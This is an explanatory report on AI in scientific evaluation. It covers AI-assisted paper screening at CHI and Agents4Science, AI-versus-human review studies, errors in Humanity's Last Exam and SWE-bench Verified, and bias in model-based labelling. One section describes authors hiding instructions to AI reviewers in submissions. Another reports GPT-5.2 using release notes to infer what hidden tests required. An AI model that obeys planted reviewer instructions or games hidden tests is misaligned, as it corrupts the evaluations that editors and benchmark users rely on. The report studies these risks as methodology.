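CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, is piloting narrower AI tools for 2027. In *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that no AI system decides whether a paper is accepted or rejected. They add that a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard unless it is clear who sees the output and what they do with it.

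| Task | What the tool does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Reports missing reviewer details, invalid researcher IDs and too few topic descriptors | Authors fix the problems within a short period |
| Matching | Suggests three reviewers for each paper | The associate chair handling the paper accepts them or finds others |
| Desk rejection | Flags papers that may be unfit for review, for example because they are unfinished or out of scope | Chairs check each flagged paper and decide |
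| Assisted desk rejection | Assesses each paper against a rubric covering originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | If the report suggests rejection, the associate chair reads the paper and decides, and two more senior chairs confirm any rejection |

The sources disagree about the last row. The undated process page describes the rubric report as in use, but Cox and colleagues' post of 29 August 2026 marks it as not used in CHI 2027. The dated post is probably more reliable.

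At Agents4Science, papers with low scores were rejected before any person read them. At CHI, chairs read the papers that the tool flags, and the rest go on to human reviewers. Chairs can therefore catch a wrong flag, and reviewers can catch a bad paper that the tool missed, but this saves less reading than the Agents4Science approach. If the tool flags unconventional papers more often, those papers still face an extra hurdle, even when the chairs judge each one fairly. Cox and colleagues ask whether AI could disadvantage qualitative, critical or design-led work.

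### Measuring the quality of reviews

Whether a model should decide which submissions advance or only advise the people who decide depends partly on how good its reviews are. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts of 82 papers that *Nature* and its sister journals had published together with their reviews. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of papers in their own subfields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether each correct one was significant, and whether each one of at least marginal significance came with enough evidence.

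GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

The scoring probably favours the models. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so human reviewers who added minor points after the important ones would lower their percentage. The models also attached supporting quotations to each claim, which helps them on the question about evidence. When the team judged whole reviews instead, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's project page.

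Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. By another measure in the same paper, one human reviewer raises 25.8% of the points that another raises, so the 3.1% must use a different definition of overlap. The gap between 21.0% and 3.1% still suggests that a second or third model adds less to a screening panel than a second or third person. Adding a single model to a human panel is more useful, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart.

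*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared whole AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service founded at Harvard that pays experts to comment on academics' drafts before submission. Authors and former journal editors thought highly of these reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, from another developer, judged which review in each pair was better. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

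GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict is the less convincing result, because models may be biased towards machine-written text even when it comes from another model family. King and Worthington tested for this by having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. The editors' verdict does not have that problem, but it rests on few judgements. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 judgements, which is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 30 judgements concern only ten papers. Even so, the editors clearly leaned towards the AI reviews.

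Both studies show that a single AI review can match or beat a good human one, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They differ on errors. King and Worthington found incorrect claims in the AI reviews at about a third of the human rate, whereas Kim and colleagues found more errors from models than from the top-rated human. This could be because King and Worthington used a newer model, or because Kim and colleagues set a harder standard by choosing the best of up to three human reviewers. King and Worthington also cite other comparisons with mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, but two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

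King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews. Kim and colleagues conclude that models should complement human reviewers, which is safer on present evidence. King and Worthington compared one AI review per paper with one human review, so they could not have detected the overlap between AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues found. They acknowledge that AI reviewing may make science more uniform and that they did not measure its collective effects.

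Neither study tested the ability to tell good papers from bad ones, which is what a screen needs most. All the papers in Kim and colleagues' study had been published, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. A reviewer can give excellent advice on individual drafts but still rank them badly.

### Ranking papers in pairs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *From Replication to Redesign*, tested ranking directly. They showed GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, two papers at a time and asked which was better. To turn many such choices into one ranking they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a strength. The chance that a paper of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* is

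1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A paper one unit stronger than its rival should win about 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Zhang and colleagues needed fewer than 2% of all possible pairs to rank the 7,158 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. The method also avoids differences between harsh and generous scorers, because the model never gives a score. When GPT-4o mini rated papers from 1 to 10 instead, most ratings clustered around 6 and 7.

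Papers chosen by pairwise ranking received 20.00 citations on average, about the same as those that human reviewers had accepted (19.36). Papers chosen by the model's ratings received 11.41, and a random selection 8.56. But the ranking accepted only 41.0% of the papers that the reviewers had accepted. Zhang and colleagues call this roughly on par with the 48.0% agreement between the NeurIPS committees of 2021. But the ranking and the reviewers each accepted 31% of the submissions, so 31% agreement would be expected by chance. The Agents4Science threshold also let through 31% of papers. If the human decisions are the standard, a screen of that size based on this ranking would have rejected 59% of the worthy papers.

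The ranking also changed which kinds of work succeeded. The acceptance rate for papers on learning theory was 50% under human review and 12% under the ranking. For robotics, the rates were 32% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues represented the meaning of each abstract numerically and measured the novelty of a paper's topic by the distance between its abstract and the most similar one at the same conference. By this measure, the ranking's top papers were less novel than the human reviewers' top papers, and the difference was statistically significant at three of five conferences. Ten institutions supplied 43.8% of the ranking's top papers for ICLR 2023, compared with 27.0% of the human reviewers' choices. For 2024, the figures were 37.2% and 26.7%.

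These biases may help explain the good result on citations. Papers on crowded topics and from famous institutions probably attract more citations whatever their quality, so a ranking that favours them will look good by that measure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a circularity on the human side too, because acceptance at a conference makes a paper more visible and so brings it citations. That put the ranking at a disadvantage, since it had to find well-cited papers even among those the conference had rejected. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku also beat the rating method when they compared pairs, but these are old models, and newer ones may have different preferences.

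### Authors who write for the model

Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The Agents4Science organisers scanned every submission for such text, found it in two papers, and accepted neither. The scan may have missed others, so two is a minimum. The risk grows when the same model reads every submission, because a trick that works on it once may work for everyone who uses it, whereas human reviewers are less likely to share the same weakness.

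Authors can also adapt their papers to the model without cheating. King and Worthington propose that authors submit their paper with an AI review generated from the journal's official prompt and a reply to that review. An author could then run the prompt before submitting and revise until the review is favourable. The revisions may improve the paper or only make it suit the model, and the editor cannot tell which from the review. King and Worthington's proposal partly addresses this by letting the editor run prompts that authors have not seen.

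### Screening a competition

The evidence on research papers applies only partly to essay competitions. James Zou, who helped organise Agents4Science, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that AI is strongest at finding checkable inconsistencies and technical issues, and weaker at judging novelty and significance. Similarly, respondents to the AAAI survey rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues. A contest essay offers less to check than a technical paper, and contests often reward originality.

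Rejecting entries by their average score can also hurt original work. Under the Agents4Science threshold, an essay that three models score 4, 4 and 4 passes, but one they score 6, 3 and 2 does not. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers* recommends sending such disagreements to people. That can take a lot of reading, since scores at Agents4Science differed by three points or more on about 124 papers, while the experts read 79.

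The foundation with 2,000 essays and time to read 350 could instead have the model pass only 290, and spend the other 60 readings on essays drawn at random from the 1,710 rejects. If 45 of those rejects were worthy, the judges would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If they found none, the rejects might still include as many as 80 or so worthy essays, so an audit of this size can reveal a very bad screen but can't confirm that a screen is good. The organisers should mix the 60 in with the essays that passed, so the judges don't know which ones the model rejected, and let any good ones compete for the prize.

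## Choosing test questions by whether models fail them

People who build difficult tests for AI often keep a question only if chosen models answer it wrongly, whereas systematic reviewers and contest organisers use models to keep the items that look most promising. Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly makes a test hard, but it also favours questions whose official answer is wrong and puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage.

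Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a prominent example. This benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older exam covering many academic subjects.

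### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly academics and others with graduate degrees, contributed questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each submission had to include the question, the answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. Questions called for either a short exact response or a choice from at least five options. The answer had to be one that experts would accept and that a simple web search would not find. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each, for a total of $500,000. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

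Before any human reviewed a question, the submission system gave it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Questions without an image also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with the contributor's answer key. A question with an exact answer could go on to human review only if every model got it wrong.

Phan and colleagues give two different rules for screening multiple-choice questions. According to the appendix, one model could answer correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. Some allowance makes sense, because if six models guessed among five options, at least one would be right 74% of the time. According to the main text, the models' average score had to be worse than random guessing. These rules can conflict. If one of four models picks the right answer from five options, the question passes the first rule but fails the second, because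 the average score is 25% and guessing would give 20%.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, gives the number of questions at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated them and went to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of human review | 6,000 |
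| Questions in the public set | 2,500 |

The organisers also kept a private set, to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public questions.

The human reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. In the first round, one to three of them scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the best questions. The instructions estimated three to five minutes for a whole review, and reviewers did not have to verify a rationale that would take more than five minutes to check. In that time, a reviewer could see whether an answer to a graduate-level question looked plausible but could rarely work out the answer. After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

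### Why wrong answer keys survive

A question can defeat a model because it is hard or because its key is wrong. In the second case, a model that gives the correct answer counts as having failed. Let *w* be the share of submitted keys that are wrong, *a* the chance that at least one filter model matches a correct key, and *b* the chance that at least one matches a wrong key. By Bayes' rule,

share of survivors with wrong keys = *w*(1 − *b*) / [*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)].

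Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong answer keys, and the models match a wrong key 2% of the time. The table compares a weaker and a stronger set of filter models.

| | Models match 60% of correct keys | Models match 90% of correct keys |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with correct keys (from 950) | 380 | 95 |
| Survivors with wrong keys (from 50) | 49 | 49 |
| Share of survivors with wrong keys | 11% | 34% |

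Filtering with the stronger models removes more of the good questions than filtering with the weaker ones. The same 49 questions with wrong keys remain in both cases, so they make up a larger share of what is left after the stronger models. Adding more models to the filter has a similar effect, because a good question then stays only if every model gets it wrong.

Stronger filter models therefore require stricter human checking. To bring the share of wrong answer keys back down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch 59% of the wrong keys left by the weaker filter and 90% of those left by the stronger one, even if they never threw out a good question.

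In HLE, about 19% of the 70,000 attempts got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of these got past the models, they would have made up about 26% of what the human reviewers received. This estimate is rough because the attempts probably include several versions of the same question.

The prizes made the problem worse. A contributor who saw every model fail could not tell from that whether the question was hard or the answer key was wrong, and a question with a wrong key could win the same money if no reviewer noticed. The GPT-4o grader also let easy questions through when it marked a correct answer wrong because it was in an unfamiliar form. Reviewers were instructed to watch for this.

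### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, examined HLE's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading according to published research. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, says the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both independent experts and Crow, FutureHouse's literature-searching agent. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

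One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. Models easily fail a question like this, but it tests whether they can guess what the contributor had in mind.

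Phan and colleagues also audited the benchmark. They had experts from American research universities check 300 questions, removed or revised questions elsewhere in the set that had problems like those the experts found, and then had experts check another 300. The contributors could reply to any objection. In the end, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and with a sample of 300 the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 20%. After FutureHouse's audit, Phan and colleagues organised a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18% of them.

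Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how an error is defined. When Phan and colleagues counted every question that even one expert objected to, their 18% rose to 25%. This stricter count includes some sound questions, because in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. The more lenient count gives a say to the question's writer, who has a reason to defend it. Some HLE answers also come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. The true rate for these subjects is probably between 18% and 29%.

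*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the answer key to find strong disagreements between humans and models. Internal experts made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged and 1,143 after revision, and classified 689 as uncertain.

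Only 27% of the questions therefore passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong keys. Many of the revisions fixed only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise to decide. The results on the text-only questions give an estimate of what share had changes that could affect scores. Correcting the set raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points on the questions with a revised problem or answer. If its accuracy on the rest stayed the same, those questions make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models. That range includes unclear or badly formatted questions as well as wrong keys, so it is roughly in line with the other audits.

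These results also partly test the Bayesian explanation. If a question survived the filter because its key was wrong, it should be easier than the other survivors once someone corrects the key. All seven models scored higher on the revised questions than on the whole corrected set. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the revised questions and 43.3% overall, and Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% and 29.0%. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were nearly the same, at 48.9% and 48.2%.

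This pattern has other possible explanations. Models helped to find the errors and sometimes suggested repairs, so the experts may have leaned towards answers that models give. The uncertain questions also remained in the full set, and if many of them have wrong answer keys, they lower the overall score. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested, but the corrections do not appear to have favoured Qwen. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, while the other models gained between 7.8 and 11.5.

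None of the audits shows how many wrong keys the filter itself added. Contributors may make more mistakes on difficult questions even without a filter. To separate the two causes, the organisers could ask experts to check a random sample of all 70,000 attempts, including those the models answered correctly.

### Flawed tests among the tasks a model failed

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code. Tests that the model has not seen serve as the answer key, and the model succeeds if its code passes them. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three engineers per task.

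OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers found. At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name the description never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had assorted problems.

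OpenAI filtered on model failure when it chose which tasks to audit, after the benchmark had been built, but this concentrated the flaws in the same way. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the tasks that o3 struggled with. The 59% rate should not be applied to the other 362 tasks, because o3's success on them shows that their tests accept at least one solution.

An audit of only the questions a model failed misses errors on which the model and the answer key agree, as discrepant analysis does in medicine. Tests that accept faulty code would usually be in tasks that o3 passed, so correcting only the tasks it failed can raise models' scores but not lower them. Audits of HLE run the same risk when they concentrate on questions where models disagree with the key.

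If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one of them, its reasoning used knowledge of the software's release notes to infer what the hidden tests required. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so all of them had probably been trained on part of the benchmark. HLE's questions are also public, so a model could learn HLE's wrong answers in the same way.

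OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models went from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. A later OpenAI post describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which a pipeline flagged likely flaws by examining models' attempts and failures.

### The disadvantage of being a filter

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 50 right, only A gets another 10 right, only B gets a different 10 right, and both get the remaining 30 wrong. If the organisers remove every question that A answers correctly, 40 remain. A scores zero on them and B scores 25%, although the two models are equally good. This is a form of the circular analysis found in neuroscience, because the organisers use A's answers both to choose the questions and to score A.

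In practice, a filter model scores a little above zero on the questions it helped select, because its answers vary from run to run. If it gets a question right one time in three, the question has a two-in-three chance of being kept after a single check, and the model may then answer it correctly in the real test. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on HLE are partly by design, and they warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

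Their first results include four filter models and four others. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini cannot read images, so their scores are for text-only questions.

| Filter models | Accuracy | Other models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Grok 2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% |
| o1 | 8.0% | o3-mini | 13.4% |

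The other models scored higher on average, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the filter. DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1 is within the margin of error. o3-mini beat o1 by more than five points, largely because of mathematics, where it scored 18.6% on text-only questions, compared with 7.4% for o1. Either o3-mini was better at mathematics, or the filter had removed mathematics questions that o1 could answer. o3-mini also graded all the models' answers, including its own, but it had little room to favour its own answers because it only had to compare each one with the key.

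Comparing scores with guessing gives better evidence that the filter affected them. About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice. If these all had five options, a model that guessed on them and got everything else wrong would score 4.8%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. Some questions have more options, which lowers the guessing score, but GPT-4o's 2.7% is still below it unless the average number of options is about nine or more.

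Grok 2 also scored below 4.8%, although it was not used to filter the questions. One likely reason is that models make correlated errors, so other models tend to choose the same wrong options as the filter models. Filtering may therefore lower the other models' scores too, which would make the gap between filter and non-filter models smaller than the total effect of filtering.

The bias can exaggerate progress from one generation of models to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a filter model, scored 4.1%, and its successor Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%. Some of that gain may have arisen because the questions were not filtered against the newer model. Four of the six filter models were from OpenAI, so later OpenAI models could also be at a disadvantage if they know the same things as their predecessors, but nobody has measured this effect.

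Filtering also makes models look overconfident. Models taking HLE state their confidence in each answer, and Phan and colleagues report gaps between confidence and accuracy of 73% to 89%, which they interpret as a sign of hallucination. But suppose a well-calibrated model is right on 60% of the questions where it states 60% confidence. If the organisers keep only the questions it got wrong, it will still state 60% confidence but score close to zero. Wrong answer keys widen the gap further. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% after the corrections.

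Scores have since moved well away from zero. Zhai and colleagues tested newer models on the text-only questions in early 2026.

| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

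Models released since then probably score higher. The corrections raised every score by nearly eight points or more but did not reverse the order of any two models, so the flawed questions affected the models' scores more than their ranking. None of these seven models was a filter, so the direct disadvantage of being one does not affect comparisons between them. Flawed questions may affect rankings more as models improve, because wrong keys become a larger share of the questions that a model still fails. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a perfect solver would score only about 85%, and two models near that level would differ mainly in how often they happened to match wrong answers.

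### Keeping the questions hard with less bias

Filtering by model failure still saves reviewers time in finding hard questions. At five minutes per question, reading all 70,000 attempts once would take about 5,800 hours, while reading the 13,000 that passed the filter takes about 1,100. A benchmark built without the filter might also have been too easy from the start to tell the leading models apart, as MMLU had become. HLE still separated the best models by tens of points a year after its release.

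The organisers of a new benchmark could use filter models that they do not intend to rank, or mark the filter models in the results. This removes the direct disadvantage, though models that make similar errors may still score too low. It reduces the share of remaining questions with wrong answer keys only if the filter models are also weaker, because weaker models remove fewer good questions. However, this makes the test easier.

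A better remedy for wrong keys is to have a second expert solve each remaining question without seeing the answer. In the earlier example, the stronger filter left 95 good questions and 49 bad ones. If the second expert matches 80% of the correct keys and 2% of the wrong ones, and the organisers keep only the matches, about 76 good questions and one bad one remain. The check discards 19 good questions and takes a lot of expert time. A suitable second expert may be hard to find for the most specialised questions, but the organisers need one only for questions the models have already failed. They could also withhold the prize until the second expert agrees.

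To measure the filter's effect on scores, organisers could keep a random tenth of the questions that the models answered correctly and count each of them ten times. Combining these with the questions the models failed would give an estimate of every model's score on all the submissions. The models used for filtering would have to answer the questions again, because their first answers determined which questions were kept. Scores on this wider set would be higher and less useful for separating the best models, so organisers could publish them next to the scores on the hard questions.

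## Labelling data with a model, and how label errors become false findings

Labelling errors can have wider effects than an error in a test's answer key, which affects the scores on one question. When researchers have a model label thousands of texts and then compare groups of those texts, small error rates can make the groups appear to differ when they don't.

Suppose political scientists want to know whether party A's candidates attack their opponents online more often than party B's. They have 2,000 posts from each party, too many to read closely, so they use a model to label each post as an attack or not.

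### From codebook to result

The researchers first write a codebook, which has to settle questions such as whether criticising a policy counts as attacking the person who proposed it. Many researchers skip this step. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used language models as measuring instruments, for a total of 50 tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one prompt, researchers asked whether a post was offensive but did not define the term. In a simulation described in *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete codebook biased the final estimate even as the model's error rate approached zero, and a statistical correction did not remove the bias.

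Next, the researchers write a prompt containing the codebook, one post and the permitted answers, and a program repeats this for every post. The program has to turn each reply into a category, which is difficult when the model refuses to answer or adds an explanation. Desai and colleagues found a description of this step for only six of the 50 tasks. One team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the question until the model gave a number. If a filter blocks the most vicious posts and party A writes most of those, discarding them makes party A look more polite than it is.

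Before the full run, the researchers try the prompt on a random pilot sample of posts from both parties. At least two people label the sample without seeing the model's answers. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara warn in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that having people review a model's labels instead can distort the evaluation of the model. The researchers then read the disagreements and revise the codebook. Because the codebook is now fitted to the pilot sample, measuring accuracy on that sample would be double dipping, so they need a fresh one. Finally, they freeze the prompt and the model version, label all 4,000 posts and compare the two parties' shares of attacks.

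*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of the texts for validation. A percentage is a poor guide, since precision depends mostly on the number of labelled texts, and 5% is an ample 5,000 texts in a collection of 100,000 but only 50 in a collection of 1,000. One team in Desai and colleagues' review compared the model with human labels on just 50 of 68,000 posts. If 5% of the posts had the property being labelled, that sample would contain two or three of them, far too few to estimate recall. For eight of the 50 tasks in the review, the papers reported no validation. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a review of software engineering research, found that many model-assisted tasks came with no discussion of how the model might threaten the study's validity.

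### How closely models agree with people

Enthusiasm for labelling with models owes a lot to *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), an early study that compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. Crowd workers do small tasks for small payments on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than they were on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth as much as theirs. ChatGPT was also more consistent than the human annotators.

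Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled all the texts using the same codebooks, and 165 crowd workers labelled a subset. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less than the models did, which makes them a low standard for judging a model's labels.

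Smaller checks have given similar results. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol labelled why AI agents had failed at tasks. It agreed with two human annotators on 88.0% of decisions, while the annotators agreed with each other on 86.8%. Newer models do not always agree more closely with people. In *PragReST* (2026), models categorised errors in understanding implied meaning, a task on which three people agreed with each other about 84% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them 83% of the time, and the much newer GPT-5.5 only 77%.

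Nakamura and colleagues set a fairly low human standard, because they labelled without training, practice or discussion. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the codebooks that it and the other models then applied, so the instructions may suit models. They repeated the analysis with original codebooks from three papers and reached the same main findings, so GPT-5.5's involvement probably doesn't explain the result. A more serious limitation for anyone comparing two groups is that an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements fall equally on both.

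### Settling disagreements and sorting notes

Some researchers have two people label everything and use a model only to settle their disagreements. The model then labels only contested texts, on which it is much less reliable. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by setting aside one of the three coders at a time. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the coder set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. On the remaining tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. A coin toss would match the third coder half the time. A team that wants to use a model as a tie-breaker should therefore test it on contested texts, since its accuracy on all texts overstates its accuracy on those.

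A model used as a tie-breaker can also create a difference between groups. If the two people disagree about 20% of each party's posts, and the model labels 70% of party A's contested posts as attacks but only 50% of party B's, it adds four percentage points to the gap between the parties.

Fixing the codebook is often the better response to disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one task, agreement between the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models improved too, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. For texts that remain ambiguous, the researchers suggest reporting a range. If 25% of posts are clearly attacks and another 10% could be read either way, the share of attacks is between 25% and 35%.

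A model can also organise notes that people have already written. Suppose the judges of an essay competition leave comments such as "clever, but who would pay for it?", and the organisers want to know how often the judges complained about cost. They give the model the comments and a list of categories. The judges still make the observations, but the model determines which remarks count as the same complaint, and it may file a comment with two complaints under only one of them. It may also misinterpret comments from judges who write tersely or in a second language, and so undercount their complaints. The organisers keep the original comments, so they can check any category by reading the comments filed under it, although this won't recover anything a judge noticed but didn't write down.

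### How errors change a measured share

For a true share *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the earlier formula for the measured share is the same as

measured share = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a panel of models that looked for errors in machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The author checked 500 items and judged that 190 of them, or 38%, contained errors. The panel flagged 97.4% of these, but only 64.5% of all the items it flagged were among the 190. This implies about 102 false alarms among the 310 sound translations, a false-positive rate of 33%. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.38 × 0.974 + 0.62 × 0.33, or about 57%, from the panel's labels, compared with 38% from the author's.

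If error rates are the same in two groups, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by *r* − *f*. With the Pali panel's rates, a true difference of ten points would appear as about six and a half, and a researcher would need roughly 2.4 times as many texts to detect it.

Unequal error rates can do more harm. In the example of the two parties, suppose 20% of each party's posts are attacks and the model finds 85% of them. Party B's candidates are more sarcastic, so the model mislabels 12% of their harmless posts as attacks, compared with 5% of party A's.

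| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True attacks | 400 | 400 |
| True attacks labelled as attacks | 340 | 340 |
| Other posts labelled as attacks | 80 | 192 |
| Measured share of attacks | 21.0% | 26.6% |

The gap of 5.6 points is about four times its standard error of 1.3 points, the typical size of a chance difference between samples this large. Chance alone would produce such a gap about three times in 100,000. The researchers would confidently report that party B is nastier, although the parties behave identically. The model correctly labels about 93% of party A's posts and 87% of party B's, so its overall accuracy is about 90%, which would satisfy many reviewers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring label errors can bias results even when accuracy is above 90%.

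When the true shares are equal, the false gap is

(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)*p* + (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>)(1 − *p*).

If 20% of texts have a property, a one-point difference in false-positive rates shifts the measured gap between two groups by 0.8 points, while a one-point difference in recall shifts it by only 0.2. Researchers who study something rare should therefore worry most about unequal false-positive rates.

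A small pilot would probably not reveal the problem. If people labelled 100 posts from each party, about 80 in each set would not be attacks, and of those the model would mislabel about four of party A's and ten of party B's as attacks. That difference would usually not be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, people would have to label about 300 posts from each party.

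Sarcasm is only one possible cause. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that models may do worse on certain topics, linguistic styles or demographic groups. For numerical scores, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that errors can average zero overall and still bias a comparison. If a model scores one group half a point too high and another group of the same size half a point too low, the estimated difference between them is off by one point.

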